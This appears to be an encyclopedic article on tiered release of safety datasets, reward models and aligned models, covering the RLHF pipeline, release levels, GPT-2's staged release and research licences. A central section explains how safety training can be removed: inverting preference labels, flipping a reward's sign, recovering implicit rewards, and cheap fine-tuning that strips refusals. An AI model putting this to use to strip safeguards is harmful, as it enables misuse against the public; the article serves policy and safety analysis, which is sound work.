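# Tiered release of AI safety datasets, reward models and aligned models

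## Safety datasets, reward models, aligned models and the degrees of release

Tiered release means giving different people different degrees of access to what an AI developer has made. In AI safety, it concerns the data and models that developers use to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests. Outside researchers need this material to check and improve safety training, but some of it can also help people remove that training. The developer must therefore decide who receives it, in what form and on what terms. An artefact is anything a developer can release, such as a dataset, a reward model, a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), code or a hosted service.

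### From comparisons to an aligned model

A developer first trains a language model on large amounts of web text to predict what comes next. The result, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then continued with scraps of web text about executive orders and plant breeding. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences.

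That further training has three steps in its classic form. The developer first shows the base model examples of questions with good answers, so that it picks up the format. People then compare answers, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model's weights towards answers that score well. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this method in 2022. Lambert reports that it used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

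A Peking University project shows what each step produces. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) began with Alpaca-7B, a small model that already followed instructions and gave both harmless and harmful answers. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. Answer A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while answer B gives a full, well-organized response. Annotators first marked each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the two answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. B ranks higher for helpfulness and A for harmlessness. Because the rankings are separate, annotators don't have to decide which quality matters more.

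The artefact at this point is a safety dataset made of preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The next step turns the helpfulness labels into a reward model, which gives any answer a score $R$. The scores predict the annotators' choices through a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

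If B scores 2.0 and A scores 0.5, the formula predicts that annotators will prefer B about 82% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on the harmlessness labels in the same way, except that a higher score means a worse answer. Training uses the safe and unsafe marks to push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. This fixed zero point lets the cost model judge a single answer by itself, while an ordinary reward model's scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

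The final step trains the language model to raise its average reward while keeping its average cost under a limit. The training enforces the limit with a penalty that grows when the answers become more harmful. Lambert explains that developers usually add a second penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a reward score only approximates what people want. The Peking group ran the whole cycle three times. From the second round, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers. The group named the resulting aligned model Beaver.

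| Step | Artefact that exists afterwards | In the Peking project |
|---|---|---|
| Training on web text | Base model | LLaMA-7B, from Meta |
| Training on example answers | Instruction-following model | Alpaca-7B |
| Annotators compare answers | Safety dataset of preference pairs | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| Training on the comparisons | Reward model and cost model | Beaver reward and Beaver cost |
| Reinforcement learning against both scores | Aligned model | Beaver |

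Each of these files can be released separately. The group published its data and code, and *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) lists the Beaver reward model, cost model and aligned model as three downloads. Researchers want them because they remove the need to hire annotators again. The same paper uses the reward and cost models to train and evaluate a new system, with Beaver itself as the baseline. The dataset is also useful on its own. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that training on the two kinds of label together significantly improves helpfulness and harmlessness. The release problem starts with the labels, because those that steer a model towards harmless answers also record which answers are harmful.

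Training recipes have grown since 2023, and they now produce more artefacts. Tülu 3, which Lambert describes as fully open, used about a million preference pairs. Some developers now train a set of specialist models, each of which they could release or withhold, and merge their skills into one final model. Kimi K3 combines nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 combines more than ten.

### Files and services

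Datasets and model weights are files, so a developer cannot take them back after sharing them. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, adds that even carefully chosen recipients may pass the files on to others. The developer also has to make this permanent decision early, when the uses of a technology are hard to forecast and may depend on other technologies that do not yet exist.

A staged release can fail quickly. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, planned to offer a hosted version first and the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Removing the weights from a hosting platform afterwards can limit malicious users' access, but it helps only a little because people who have already downloaded them can still run them unmonitored (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*).

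In a hosted service, the model stays on the developer's servers, and users send requests and receive answers. The developer can change the rules, block an account or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. This control can also hurt honest users, because the developer can replace the model without notice. A researcher who must repeat an experiment on exactly the same version is better off with the model file.

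Shevlane bases a general approach, called structured access, on this difference. It lets users apply an AI system without giving them enough information to copy or alter it, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building without handing over the building. The developer needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software and others are procedural. For example, a developer who does not want a model to diagnose patients can remove medical text from the training data or turn away users who want a diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the system or rebuilding it without the restrictions, which would make the use controls largely ineffective.

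OpenAI's GPT-3 is Shevlane's early example. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. Shevlane contrasts this with DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose outputs were often offensive. Microsoft's researchers published the model without the final code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text with it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of the model. Shevlane concludes that withholding pieces of a general tool cannot separate its good uses from its bad ones.

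One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that grant it. Shevlane replies that open files let each user use the technology but give them no say in how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. This is a fair answer where such bodies exist, but the objection still holds where the developer alone writes the rules.

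### Six levels of release

Several degrees of release lie between a secret system and a public one. Solaiman's gradient, which draws on systems from 2018 to 2022, has six levels.

| Level | What an outsider receives | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and selected samples | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a period of time | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
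| Hosted | A ready-made interface for requests and outputs | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Queries from the user's own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All components, with basic documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

Outsiders can audit and study systems lower in the table more thoroughly, but developers have less control over the risks. The order is imperfect because staged release describes the timing of access rather than its depth, and GPT-2, which was released in stages, has long been downloadable. Gating, or selecting which users get access, is a separate choice that developers can add to hosted, API or downloadable release, though Solaiman considers gates on downloads unreliable because researchers share files within their circles. The scale also doesn't measure permission,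 so BLOOM is at the fully open end even though its licence forbids certain uses.

The levels also describe whole systems, but the parts of a safety project can be released at different levels. A developer can offer a reward model for download, keep the annotators' labels private and serve the aligned model through an API.

### Availability is not access

In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman and colleagues revise this view, arguing that release determines only whether a component is available. Whether anyone can use it depends on access, which they divide into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and skill) and utility (how much a given user benefits from it, for instance in their own language).

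By their figures from early 2025, running Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public, takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, worth more than $200,000 not counting servers. Users of GPT-4, whose weights are secret, paid $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and needed no hardware of their own. For most people, the closed model was more accessible. This applies to malicious users as well, since a good interface removes the need for technical skill.

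Expense is not a reliable safeguard, however. The same paper notes that a small version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, with 8 billion parameters, runs on a personal computer. The Beaver reward and cost models have about 7 billion parameters, so the need for hardware does little to limit who can use safety artefacts of this size once they are available.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-known experiment in tiered release began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The company released a much smaller version and withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the feared uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI accepted that some researchers could reproduce the model,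 but it wanted to limit their number at first and give the field time to talk. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers saw the decision as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt.

OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the experiment, explains that the intervals between releases were meant to give time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew larger. The first version had 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Four universities studied the larger models before their public release. OpenAI also published the non-commercial legal agreement it had developed for this kind of sharing, so that other organisations could use it.

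In a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell, people rated the credibility of the full GPT-2 model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead with releasing it. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company judged too low to rely on a detector alone. OpenAI also said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

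That last finding does not show that staging worked, because the result would have been the same if the model had never been dangerous. Other groups could also have cut the delay short. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the full-size model remained unavailable to the public partly because others, including Hugging Face, also chose to hold back. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access, because a smaller model is worse at everything, including harmless uses, and users could modify whatever they downloaded.

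*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access because of unflattering results. The forum post *Staged release* explains that the term "staged release" now has a looser meaning for models that never leave the developer's servers. The developer first opens the service to a few users, or with some functions switched off, and expands it later.

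Staging determines when an artefact is released. Developers have six other ways to control who can have it and what they can do with it. A licence sets legal conditions on use. A gate requires people to identify themselves, accept terms or get approval before downloading. With partial release, the developer publishes some components, such as a reward model, and withholds others. Hosted access keeps the weights on the developer's servers, where the developer can limit and monitor requests. Accreditation restricts access to people or organisations whose identity and purpose someone has checked. A termination clause ends a user's rights after a breach or another stated event.

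## How safety material can be used to remove safety behaviour

The case for each of these controls depends on what a person could do with the material. Safety datasets, reward models and aligned models all contain information about the difference between a safe answer and a harmful one. Someone who wants a model without safety behaviour can use that information too, although some forms of it help far more than others.

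### Labels that work in both directions

A label that marks one answer as safer also marks the other as less safe. The Bradley-Terry formula, which turns scores into predicted choices, shows how complete this symmetry is. Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier fraction by the same term gives a shorter version:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

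Here $r$ is an answer's score, and $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, converts any number into a probability. Suppose that A refuses a harmful request and scores 2, while B complies and scores −1. The difference is 3, so the formula predicts that annotators will choose A with a probability of 0.95. Now suppose someone swaps the labels, so that the dataset records B as the better answer. Under the same scores, that record has a probability of only 0.05, and training would change the scores until B's was higher. The swapped labels are no harder to learn than the originals, because reversing the sign of every score makes any scores that fit the original labels fit the swapped ones equally well. Developers cannot remove this property, because the comparison is the information that training needs.

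The people who make safety datasets know this. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs from the Peking University group that trained Beaver. Many of these are repeat judgements of the same text, because more than three annotators on average labelled each of the 99,734 distinct pairs. The annotators marked 55.36% of the pairs as unsafe, and they made 361,903 comparisons for helpfulness and the same number for harmlessness. Because the helpfulness ranking ignores harm, it can favour the harmful answer without anyone swapping the labels, as in the earlier serial-killer example.

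Annotators agreed on the safe or unsafe label 81.68% of the time, but on the harmlessness ranking only 60.91% of the time. The safe or unsafe label is therefore more reliable, both for developers who want to make a model safer and for anyone who wants to make one harmful. Ji and colleagues acknowledge an "inherent risk" that people could use the dataset to train harmful assistants. They condemn such use and chose a non-commercial licence.

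In *SAFER-INSTRUCT*, Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023) built 10,254 preference pairs automatically, without human annotators. They warn in their ethics statement that someone could invert the labels and train a harmful model. They call this "not a particularly new risk", because other paired data, such as sentences rewritten from one sentiment to another, can be misused in the same way. They still required users to sign a data-use agreement, partly because the data might contain personal information.

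Their comparison is right about the structure of the data but leaves out its content. Reversing a dataset of positive and negative film reviews would produce a model that writes negative reviews, while reversing a safety dataset produces a model that gives the kind of answers the dataset rejected, so the source of those answers matters. Shi and colleagues took theirs from hate speech datasets and social media posts that were already public. The safe answers also revealed little. In one version of the dataset, they were all the same one-sentence apology, and a model trained on it responded safely to 95.0% of test prompts, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 85.9% for a version with safe answers written by GPT-4. The new part of the dataset was the matching of requests to answers.

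### A score with a direction

A reward model trained on labelled answers can score answers that no annotator has seen. Whoever runs the training chooses whether the language model learns to raise or lower that score. The Peking project's cost model works as a safety tool only because the developers train the language model to lower the cost score.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed a reward. They were training a language model to continue stories in a positive tone, using people's choices among possible continuations, when a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same error flipped the penalty for drifting away from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. Because the instructions told annotators to give sexually explicit text very low ratings,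 the model soon wrote only that kind of text, however innocent the opening. The researchers noticed the problem only after training had finished.

The accident involved one early model and offensive text rather than dangerous knowledge. But it shows that a reward model built to discourage certain output can be used to train a language model to produce it, without retraining the reward model.

However, a reward model has limits as a tool for misuse. It does not generate text, so anyone misusing it also needs a language model and the means to train that model by reinforcement learning. It also makes errors. When Ji and colleagues tested a cost model on held-out data, it correctly classified 95.62% of answers as safe or unsafe, but identified the less harmful of two answers only 74.37% of the time. A released cost model is therefore a good substitute for the annotators' safety labels but a rough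 one for their rankings. If a developer publishes the cost model and withholds the labelled dataset, outsiders cannot read the harmful text but can still approximate most of the annotators' judgements about what is harmful.

Holders can also alter a reward model. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models further on 1,000 pairs that favoured harmful answers in a single field, either medicine or finance. The reward models then preferred harmful answers to general questions as well. Control reward models, trained on pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer one was marked as better, did not change in this way. Language models trained on the same harmful pairs shifted much less. Altering a reward model adds little for someone who wants a harmful score, because they can simply reverse the sign of the original score. It matters more to honest users, who might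 download an altered copy and train a model with it, believing that it rewards safety.

### The reward implied by an aligned model

A developer can withhold a reward model and still disclose much of what it holds. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed why while looking for a simpler way to train on preference pairs. They began with the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to raise the average reward while paying a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For that goal, the best possible aligned model has a known form:

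$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an answer. The starting model gives the answer a probability of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the aligned model gives it $\pi^*$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to 1. Training thus takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each one by an amount that depends on the answer's reward. Rearranging the formula recovers the reward:

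$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when someone compares two answers. The rest measures how much more likely training has made an answer, and anyone who has both models can calculate it.

Suppose the starting model gives a particular refusal a probability of 1% and a harmful answer 2%, and the aligned model gives them 4% and 0.5%. The refusal has become four times as likely and the harmful answer a quarter as likely. If $\beta$ is 1, their implied scores, leaving out the shared term, are 1.39 and −1.39. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this gap of 2.77 into a 94% preference for the refusal. Another value of $\beta$ would change the size of the gap but not which answer scores higher.

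Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. So if a developer releases both an aligned model and its starting model, others can in principle calculate how a withheld reward model would rank responses. Releasing only one of the two prevents this calculation, but withholding the starting model helps little if it is a well-known public model.

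In practice the recovered reward is less accurate. The formula is exact only if training has reached the best possible result, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* found a significant gap after two million training samples, although longer training largely closed it. The calculation also merges all the changes between the two models. Comparing Beaver with its starting model, for example, would yield a blend of reward and cost, not the separate cost score.

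An implicit reward may also be less accurate when answers are reworded. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained ordinary and implicit reward models from the same language models on the same data. In one test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the training data favoured a few fixed phrases of agreement over a few of disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary ones still scored 100%, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Razin and colleagues explain that an implicit reward depends heavily on the particular words in an answer, and that raising the probability of one phrase can lower that of another with the same meaning.

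The weakness is narrower than this result suggests. In tests on realistic data with six language models, implicit rewards did worse on paraphrased and translated answers but as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics. Razin and colleagues trained their implicit reward models for the purpose rather than recovering them from published aligned models, so it is uncertain how much accuracy would be lost in recovering them. An implicit reward is best seen as a rough copy that may be good enough for some uses.

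### How long safety training lasts in open weights

The weights are a much greater concern than the implied reward, because anyone who has them can train the model further. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute warned that people can remove safeguards from such models quickly and cheaply. Some developers use training methods designed to resist this, but the institute found that training on a few dozen examples could undo current methods within minutes. Content filters supplied with the weights offer even less protection, because users can switch them off.

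*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how much further training safeguards can withstand. Researchers usually measure this in steps, each a small update of the weights. The developers of a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred steps, and the more durable ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make them harder to remove.

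Removing safety training can be cheap even for large models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports in its literature review that one research team undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing. It also reports that researchers have removed safety training from a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Safety training can therefore be removed without open weights, but open weights make removal much cheaper.

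*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured the probability that five code-writing models would open their answer to a harmful request with a refusal. This probability ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 before harmful training and from 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards. The paper's defence kept it between 0.34 and 0.77, recovering 63% to 83% of the loss. Because the defence works during the further training, it can help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, but a person who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. The measure also covers only the opening of an answer, not how much harm the rest could do.

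Safety training is fragile because it comes after a model has acquired its knowledge from web text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Ignorance* that later training struggles to change this knowledge deeply. They instead removed documents about biology with possible weapons uses from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

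| Protection | Further training it withstood | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training and removal of knowledge after the model has learned it | Dozens of steps | Casper and colleagues |
| The best tamper-resistant training, when outsiders test it | Several hundred steps | Casper and colleagues |
| Filtering biology text out of the original training data | Up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens | O'Brien and colleagues |

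The filtering result is the most encouraging of these, but O'Brien and colleagues tested their own defence, and outside tests have lowered such figures before. They acknowledge that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist. Their models were small, and the multiple-choice questions they used tested knowledge rather than the ability to help with a real weapon. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user placed in the prompt. Adding a second defence reduced this weakness, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and dangerous information in the prompt.

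Filtering training data also does not reliably protect the behaviours that most safety datasets concern. O'Brien and colleagues found that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents. It works less reliably for tendencies, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests, because these don't depend on rare facts. Refusal is also a tendency. Filtering out biology documents can keep a model from learning some dangerous facts, but its refusal behaviour remains as easy to remove as before.

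Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of open text models with the safeguards deliberately disabled. They also note that few developers check how their models would behave after such changes. As of March 2026, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by training it on harmful data.

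### What each artefact adds to public material

Harmful text, base models and safety datasets are already easy to find, so the danger of a new release depends on what it adds to them. By this measure, aligned models are the most dangerous to release, followed by datasets and then reward models.

An aligned model is the only one of the three that can answer a harmful request by itself. Since it takes little further training to remove refusals, a developer who publishes the weights should assume that everything the model can do will be available to people who want it without safeguards. The release gives those people any capabilities that other downloadable models lack. These may be substantial for a leading model that nobody could download before, but Beaver added almost nothing because Alpaca-7B, the model it started from, already gave harmful answers. Publishing the aligned version of a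 public base model falls between these cases, because it saves misusers the work of teaching the model to follow instructions, but the underlying knowledge was already available.

Most safety datasets add little to what a misuser can already do, even though their labels are easy to reverse. Removing refusals takes a few dozen examples, which a misuser can write or find elsewhere. Harmful examples may not even be necessary, since *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites evidence that further training on innocent data also weakens safety behaviour. BeaverTails came largely from public sources, since its questions derive from earlier published collections and Alpaca-7B generated the answers. The expensive part of such a dataset is the large amount of human labour, which a developer needs for reliable safety training but a misuser can do without. Shi and colleagues report that crowd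 workers alone cost Anthropic at least $60,000 for a set of about 40,000 attempts to provoke harmful answers.

Datasets with specialist knowledge are an exception. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 documents on biology related to weapons risks both to build their filter and as the harmful training data in their tests. Other researchers had collected the documents so that developers could remove such knowledge from models. The collection belongs to a larger set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, although its contents are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

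O'Brien and colleagues suggest that getting good data may become the main obstacle to teaching a model knowledge that was filtered out of its training text. Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether data would be an obstacle either. If it is, releasing a specialist dataset could be more dangerous than releasing the filtered model it would be used on. In line with this concern, O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but not their dataset of filtered training text.

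Reward models come last because a misuser needs so much else to benefit from one. Rafailov and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as complex and often unstable, and training directly on a few examples reaches the same end with less effort. A reward model also contains no harmful answers that a person could read. It can be used to score new answers, but not to recover the ones it was trained on. Anyone with the preference pairs can train a new reward model, so a developer who has already published a dataset gains almost no protection by withholding the reward model trained on it.

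## Research-only and use-restricted licences

Ji and colleagues knew that people could misuse BeaverTails and chose a non-commercial licence to control this. A licence is written permission from a work's rights holder, usually with conditions. It is easy to add, but anyone who has the data can open it, copy it and train on it regardless of the conditions, and the developer can respond only after finding out about a breach.

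### What a licence can demand

Permissive licences let anyone use, change or sell a work, with few conditions beyond keeping the notices that name its authors. Examples are MIT and Apache-2.0, which are common for software, and CC BY, from the Creative Commons family. Restrictive licences add further conditions, and a developer can combine several in one licence.

The most familiar condition is a ban on commercial use, and CC BY-NC is the usual example. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such licences as restricting commercial use while often allowing derivatives. A student may therefore fine-tune a CC BY-NC model and post the result, but a company may not sell it. CC BY-NC-SA also requires anyone who shares a modified version to use the same or compatible terms, and CC BY-NC-ND forbids modification.

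A research-only licence is narrower than a non-commercial one. It excludes teaching, personal projects and free public services, which are non-commercial but not research. It may also exclude a company's safety team, because the team's research serves a product.

Use-based restrictions forbid specific uses, whoever the user is, and allow all others. The best-known licences of this kind are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), one of which covers the language model BLOOM. *The AI2 ImpACT License Project* (Dumas, Nam and colleagues) explains that "Open" in a RAIL licence's name means people may use and share the artefact freely as long as the same restrictions apply to later users, while D and M mean that the licence covers data or models. Some companies write their own use-based licences, such as Google's licence for its Gemma models, which forbids sexual chatbots.

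A developer can also forbid recipients from redistributing the artefact, or allow it only if each person who shares a copy binds the next recipient to the same terms. Without this flow-down duty, the developer would have no agreement with anyone who got the file second-hand. The Gemma licence includes such a duty by requiring anyone who passes on Gemma or a model made from it to supply a copy of the agreement.

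### Why "non-commercial" does not mean "safe"

A ban on commercial use can exclude people who would make models safer and admit some who would make them worse, because whether people want to make money is a poor guide to whether they want to do harm. Someone who removes a model's refusals to harass an acquaintance, or an extremist group that wants propaganda, could comply with the non-commercial condition, though they might break other laws. A company that wants its customer-service model to refuse dangerous requests could not use a safety dataset under the same condition without separate permission.

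Developers may also choose a non-commercial licence because they want to charge companies, or because they built on material that already carried the condition. According to Jewitt and colleagues, a developer whose model was trained on non-commercial data cannot resolve the conflict by giving the model a more permissive licence.

Research-only terms are closer to what a safety developer wants, but people can stretch the meaning of "research". Training a model on harmful examples is ordinary research when O'Brien and colleagues do it to test a defence, but misuse when someone does it to get a model that will help with anything. The training may be identical in both cases, and a licence provides no way to check its real purpose.

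Use-based restrictions list the uses they forbid, so they help only if the list covers the right harms. The Allen Institute for AI's list forbids work on military weapons, military surveillance, real-time biometric identification by police in public places, and predictive policing. It also forbids publishing machine-written text without saying so, and fully automated decisions without proper safeguards. It does not forbid training a model to stop refusing harmful requests. It also omits fraud and cyberattacks, although the institute counts both as harms when it rates an artefact's risk. Dumas and colleagues say they considered which uses existing law might already cover and which wording might be too vague to enforce, which may explain the gaps.

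A developer of safety data could add the missing item, with an exception for people testing defences. This would make the rule clear to honest users but would do little to deter someone planning a serious crime, who already risks prison and is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence.

### The ImpACT licences

The same institute, known as AI2 and later Ai2, produced the clearest example of a tiered licence, the ImpACT licences, which it introduced in 2023 for its open language model project, OLMo. The name stands for impact, accountability, collaboration and transparency. AI2's lawyers, ethicists and scientists wrote three licences, for low, medium and high risk, and any of them can be applied to any dataset or model. Most licensing schemes instead have one text for datasets and another for models. The AI2 team thought this was the wrong way to divide them, because a dataset of health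 records can do far more damage than a dataset of public information. Code and hosted services have separate terms.

To assign an artefact a risk level, a team scores the likelihood and impact of six groups of harm: discrimination and toxic language; leaks of private or dangerous information; misinformation; deliberate misuse; excessive trust in chatbots; and wider effects on jobs, inequality and the environment. The team then considers how novel and unique the artefact is, which brings the method close to an assessment of marginal risk. According to AI2's summary of the licences, the resulting level determines what recipients may do.

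| What the recipient may do | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the artefact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make derivatives and use them internally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share the artefact | Yes, with conditions | No | No |
| Share derivatives | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions | No |
| Use either for a forbidden purpose | No | No | No |

The conditions on sharing are the flow-down duty, credit to AI2, and a notice of any changes. AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) defines sharing to include offering a model to others through a website or an API, so a recipient cannot avoid these conditions by keeping the weights and selling access to the model.

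Suppose a university wanted to train a reward model on preference pairs made by AI2. If the pairs were licensed as low risk, the university could publish both the pairs and the reward model. If they were medium risk, it could publish the reward model but not the pairs. If they were high risk, it could use the reward model only internally. AI2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024) also reserves all rights in derivatives to AI2, whereas users of low-risk artefacts own what they make. Few academics could build a project on high-risk data under these terms.

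The first two rows of the table are the same at every level. The tiers limit how far material spreads but barely restrict private use, so anyone who obtains a high-risk dataset has what they need to train a harmful model at home. Protection therefore depends on who receives the file, which a licence alone does not determine.

The example also assumes that a reward model counts as a derivative of the pairs. AI2's plain-language summary defines derivatives to include any model trained on its data. The legal text is narrower, covering modified data and works that US copyright law would treat as derived from the data. It is uncertain whether a trained model is such a work. This is the most important question for safety datasets because they are mainly used for training.

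#### The Derivative Impact Report

The most unusual duty is to publish a short Derivative Impact Report. Before releasing a model or dataset made from a low-risk or medium-risk artefact, a developer fills in a form on AI2's website with a name, an email address, the intended use and basic facts about how they made the derivative. Dumas and colleagues list energy use, funding and the origin of the data among the report's topics. The developer receives a copy by email and posts it publicly, for example beside the model's documentation. A project that produces both a model and a dataset needs two reports, and a substantial update requires a new one. High-risk artefacts need no report because their users may not release anything.

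Developers might hesitate to disclose facts that a competitor or copyright holder could use against them in court. AI2's ImpACT licences therefore immediately end the permission of any licensee who brings a lawsuit based on what another developer put in a report. This doesn't deter a newspaper or author who never accepted an ImpACT licence, because they have no permission to lose.

AI2 calls the report a good-faith tool and relies on people to be honest. The institute can use it to learn what cooperative developers are building, and the public can compare it with what those developers do later. A dishonest developer can state a false purpose or not file a report.

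Dumas and colleagues describe community norms as AI2's primary enforcement tool and litigation as secondary. If a user breaks the use restrictions and does not fix the breach within 30 days, AI2 can end the licence and name the user publicly. Public naming could do much more harm to a university or company that depends on its reputation than to an anonymous account holder.

### Why Dolma moved to a freer licence

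AI2 tested the scheme on Dolma, a dataset of 3 trillion tokens drawn from web pages, academic papers, code, books and encyclopaedias. The institute released it in August 2023 as a medium-risk artefact (Soldaini, *Ai2 Dolma*, 2023). Researchers had to give their contact details, state their intended use, disclose any derivatives and pass on the same restrictions. They also had to agree not to use Dolma for purposes such as military surveillance or disinformation.

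The arrangement lasted eight months, until 15 April 2024, when Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, an open data licence that lets anyone copy, change and share the data as long as they credit the source. In *Making a switch* (2024), the institute explained that researchers had used Dolma in ways it had not expected. Some used it to predict which data closed models might have been trained on, some trained multilingual models, and others tested cheaper training methods. Their feedback persuaded the institute that such work needed a more flexible licence.

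Ai2 did not say which condition caused the trouble. The flow-down and reporting duties would both have affected a group that wanted to publish a multilingual model or a cleaned version of the data, and researchers could not share the original dataset at all. Under ODC-BY, people who build on Dolma can choose any licence for their own work. Earlier users could also apply the new terms to copies they already had and relicense derivatives they had already made.

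The announcement mentions neither misuse of Dolma nor any action against a user. The licence may have deterred some harmful projects, or there may have been none to deter. The institute saw enough of the burden on honest researchers to act on it, but nobody could measure the licence's benefits. Dolma is also easy to justify releasing openly, because it consists largely of public text from which the institute had tried to remove personal details and hateful content. It would be harder to decide whether to release a dataset of specialist biology documents, like the one O'Brien and colleagues held back.

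### What happens to the terms downstream

Flow-down duties work only if each person in a chain passes the terms on. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by tracing datasets and models hosted on Hugging Face to software hosted on GitHub. The researchers started with models whose pages list their training data, then searched GitHub for programs that load those models. They found 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and compared the licence labels at each step.

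In 62.3% of the chains, at least one artefact had no declared licence. The lack of a licence should leave all rights with the creator, yet the next artefact is often labelled as free to use. For example, the search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 of the applications use, has the permissive Apache-2.0 label. Of the 21 training datasets on its page, nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms, which require derivatives to keep the same conditions. Jewitt and colleagues call this replacement of rights and duties "license laundering". A few well-known datasets cause most of it, including the image collection ImageNet-1K.

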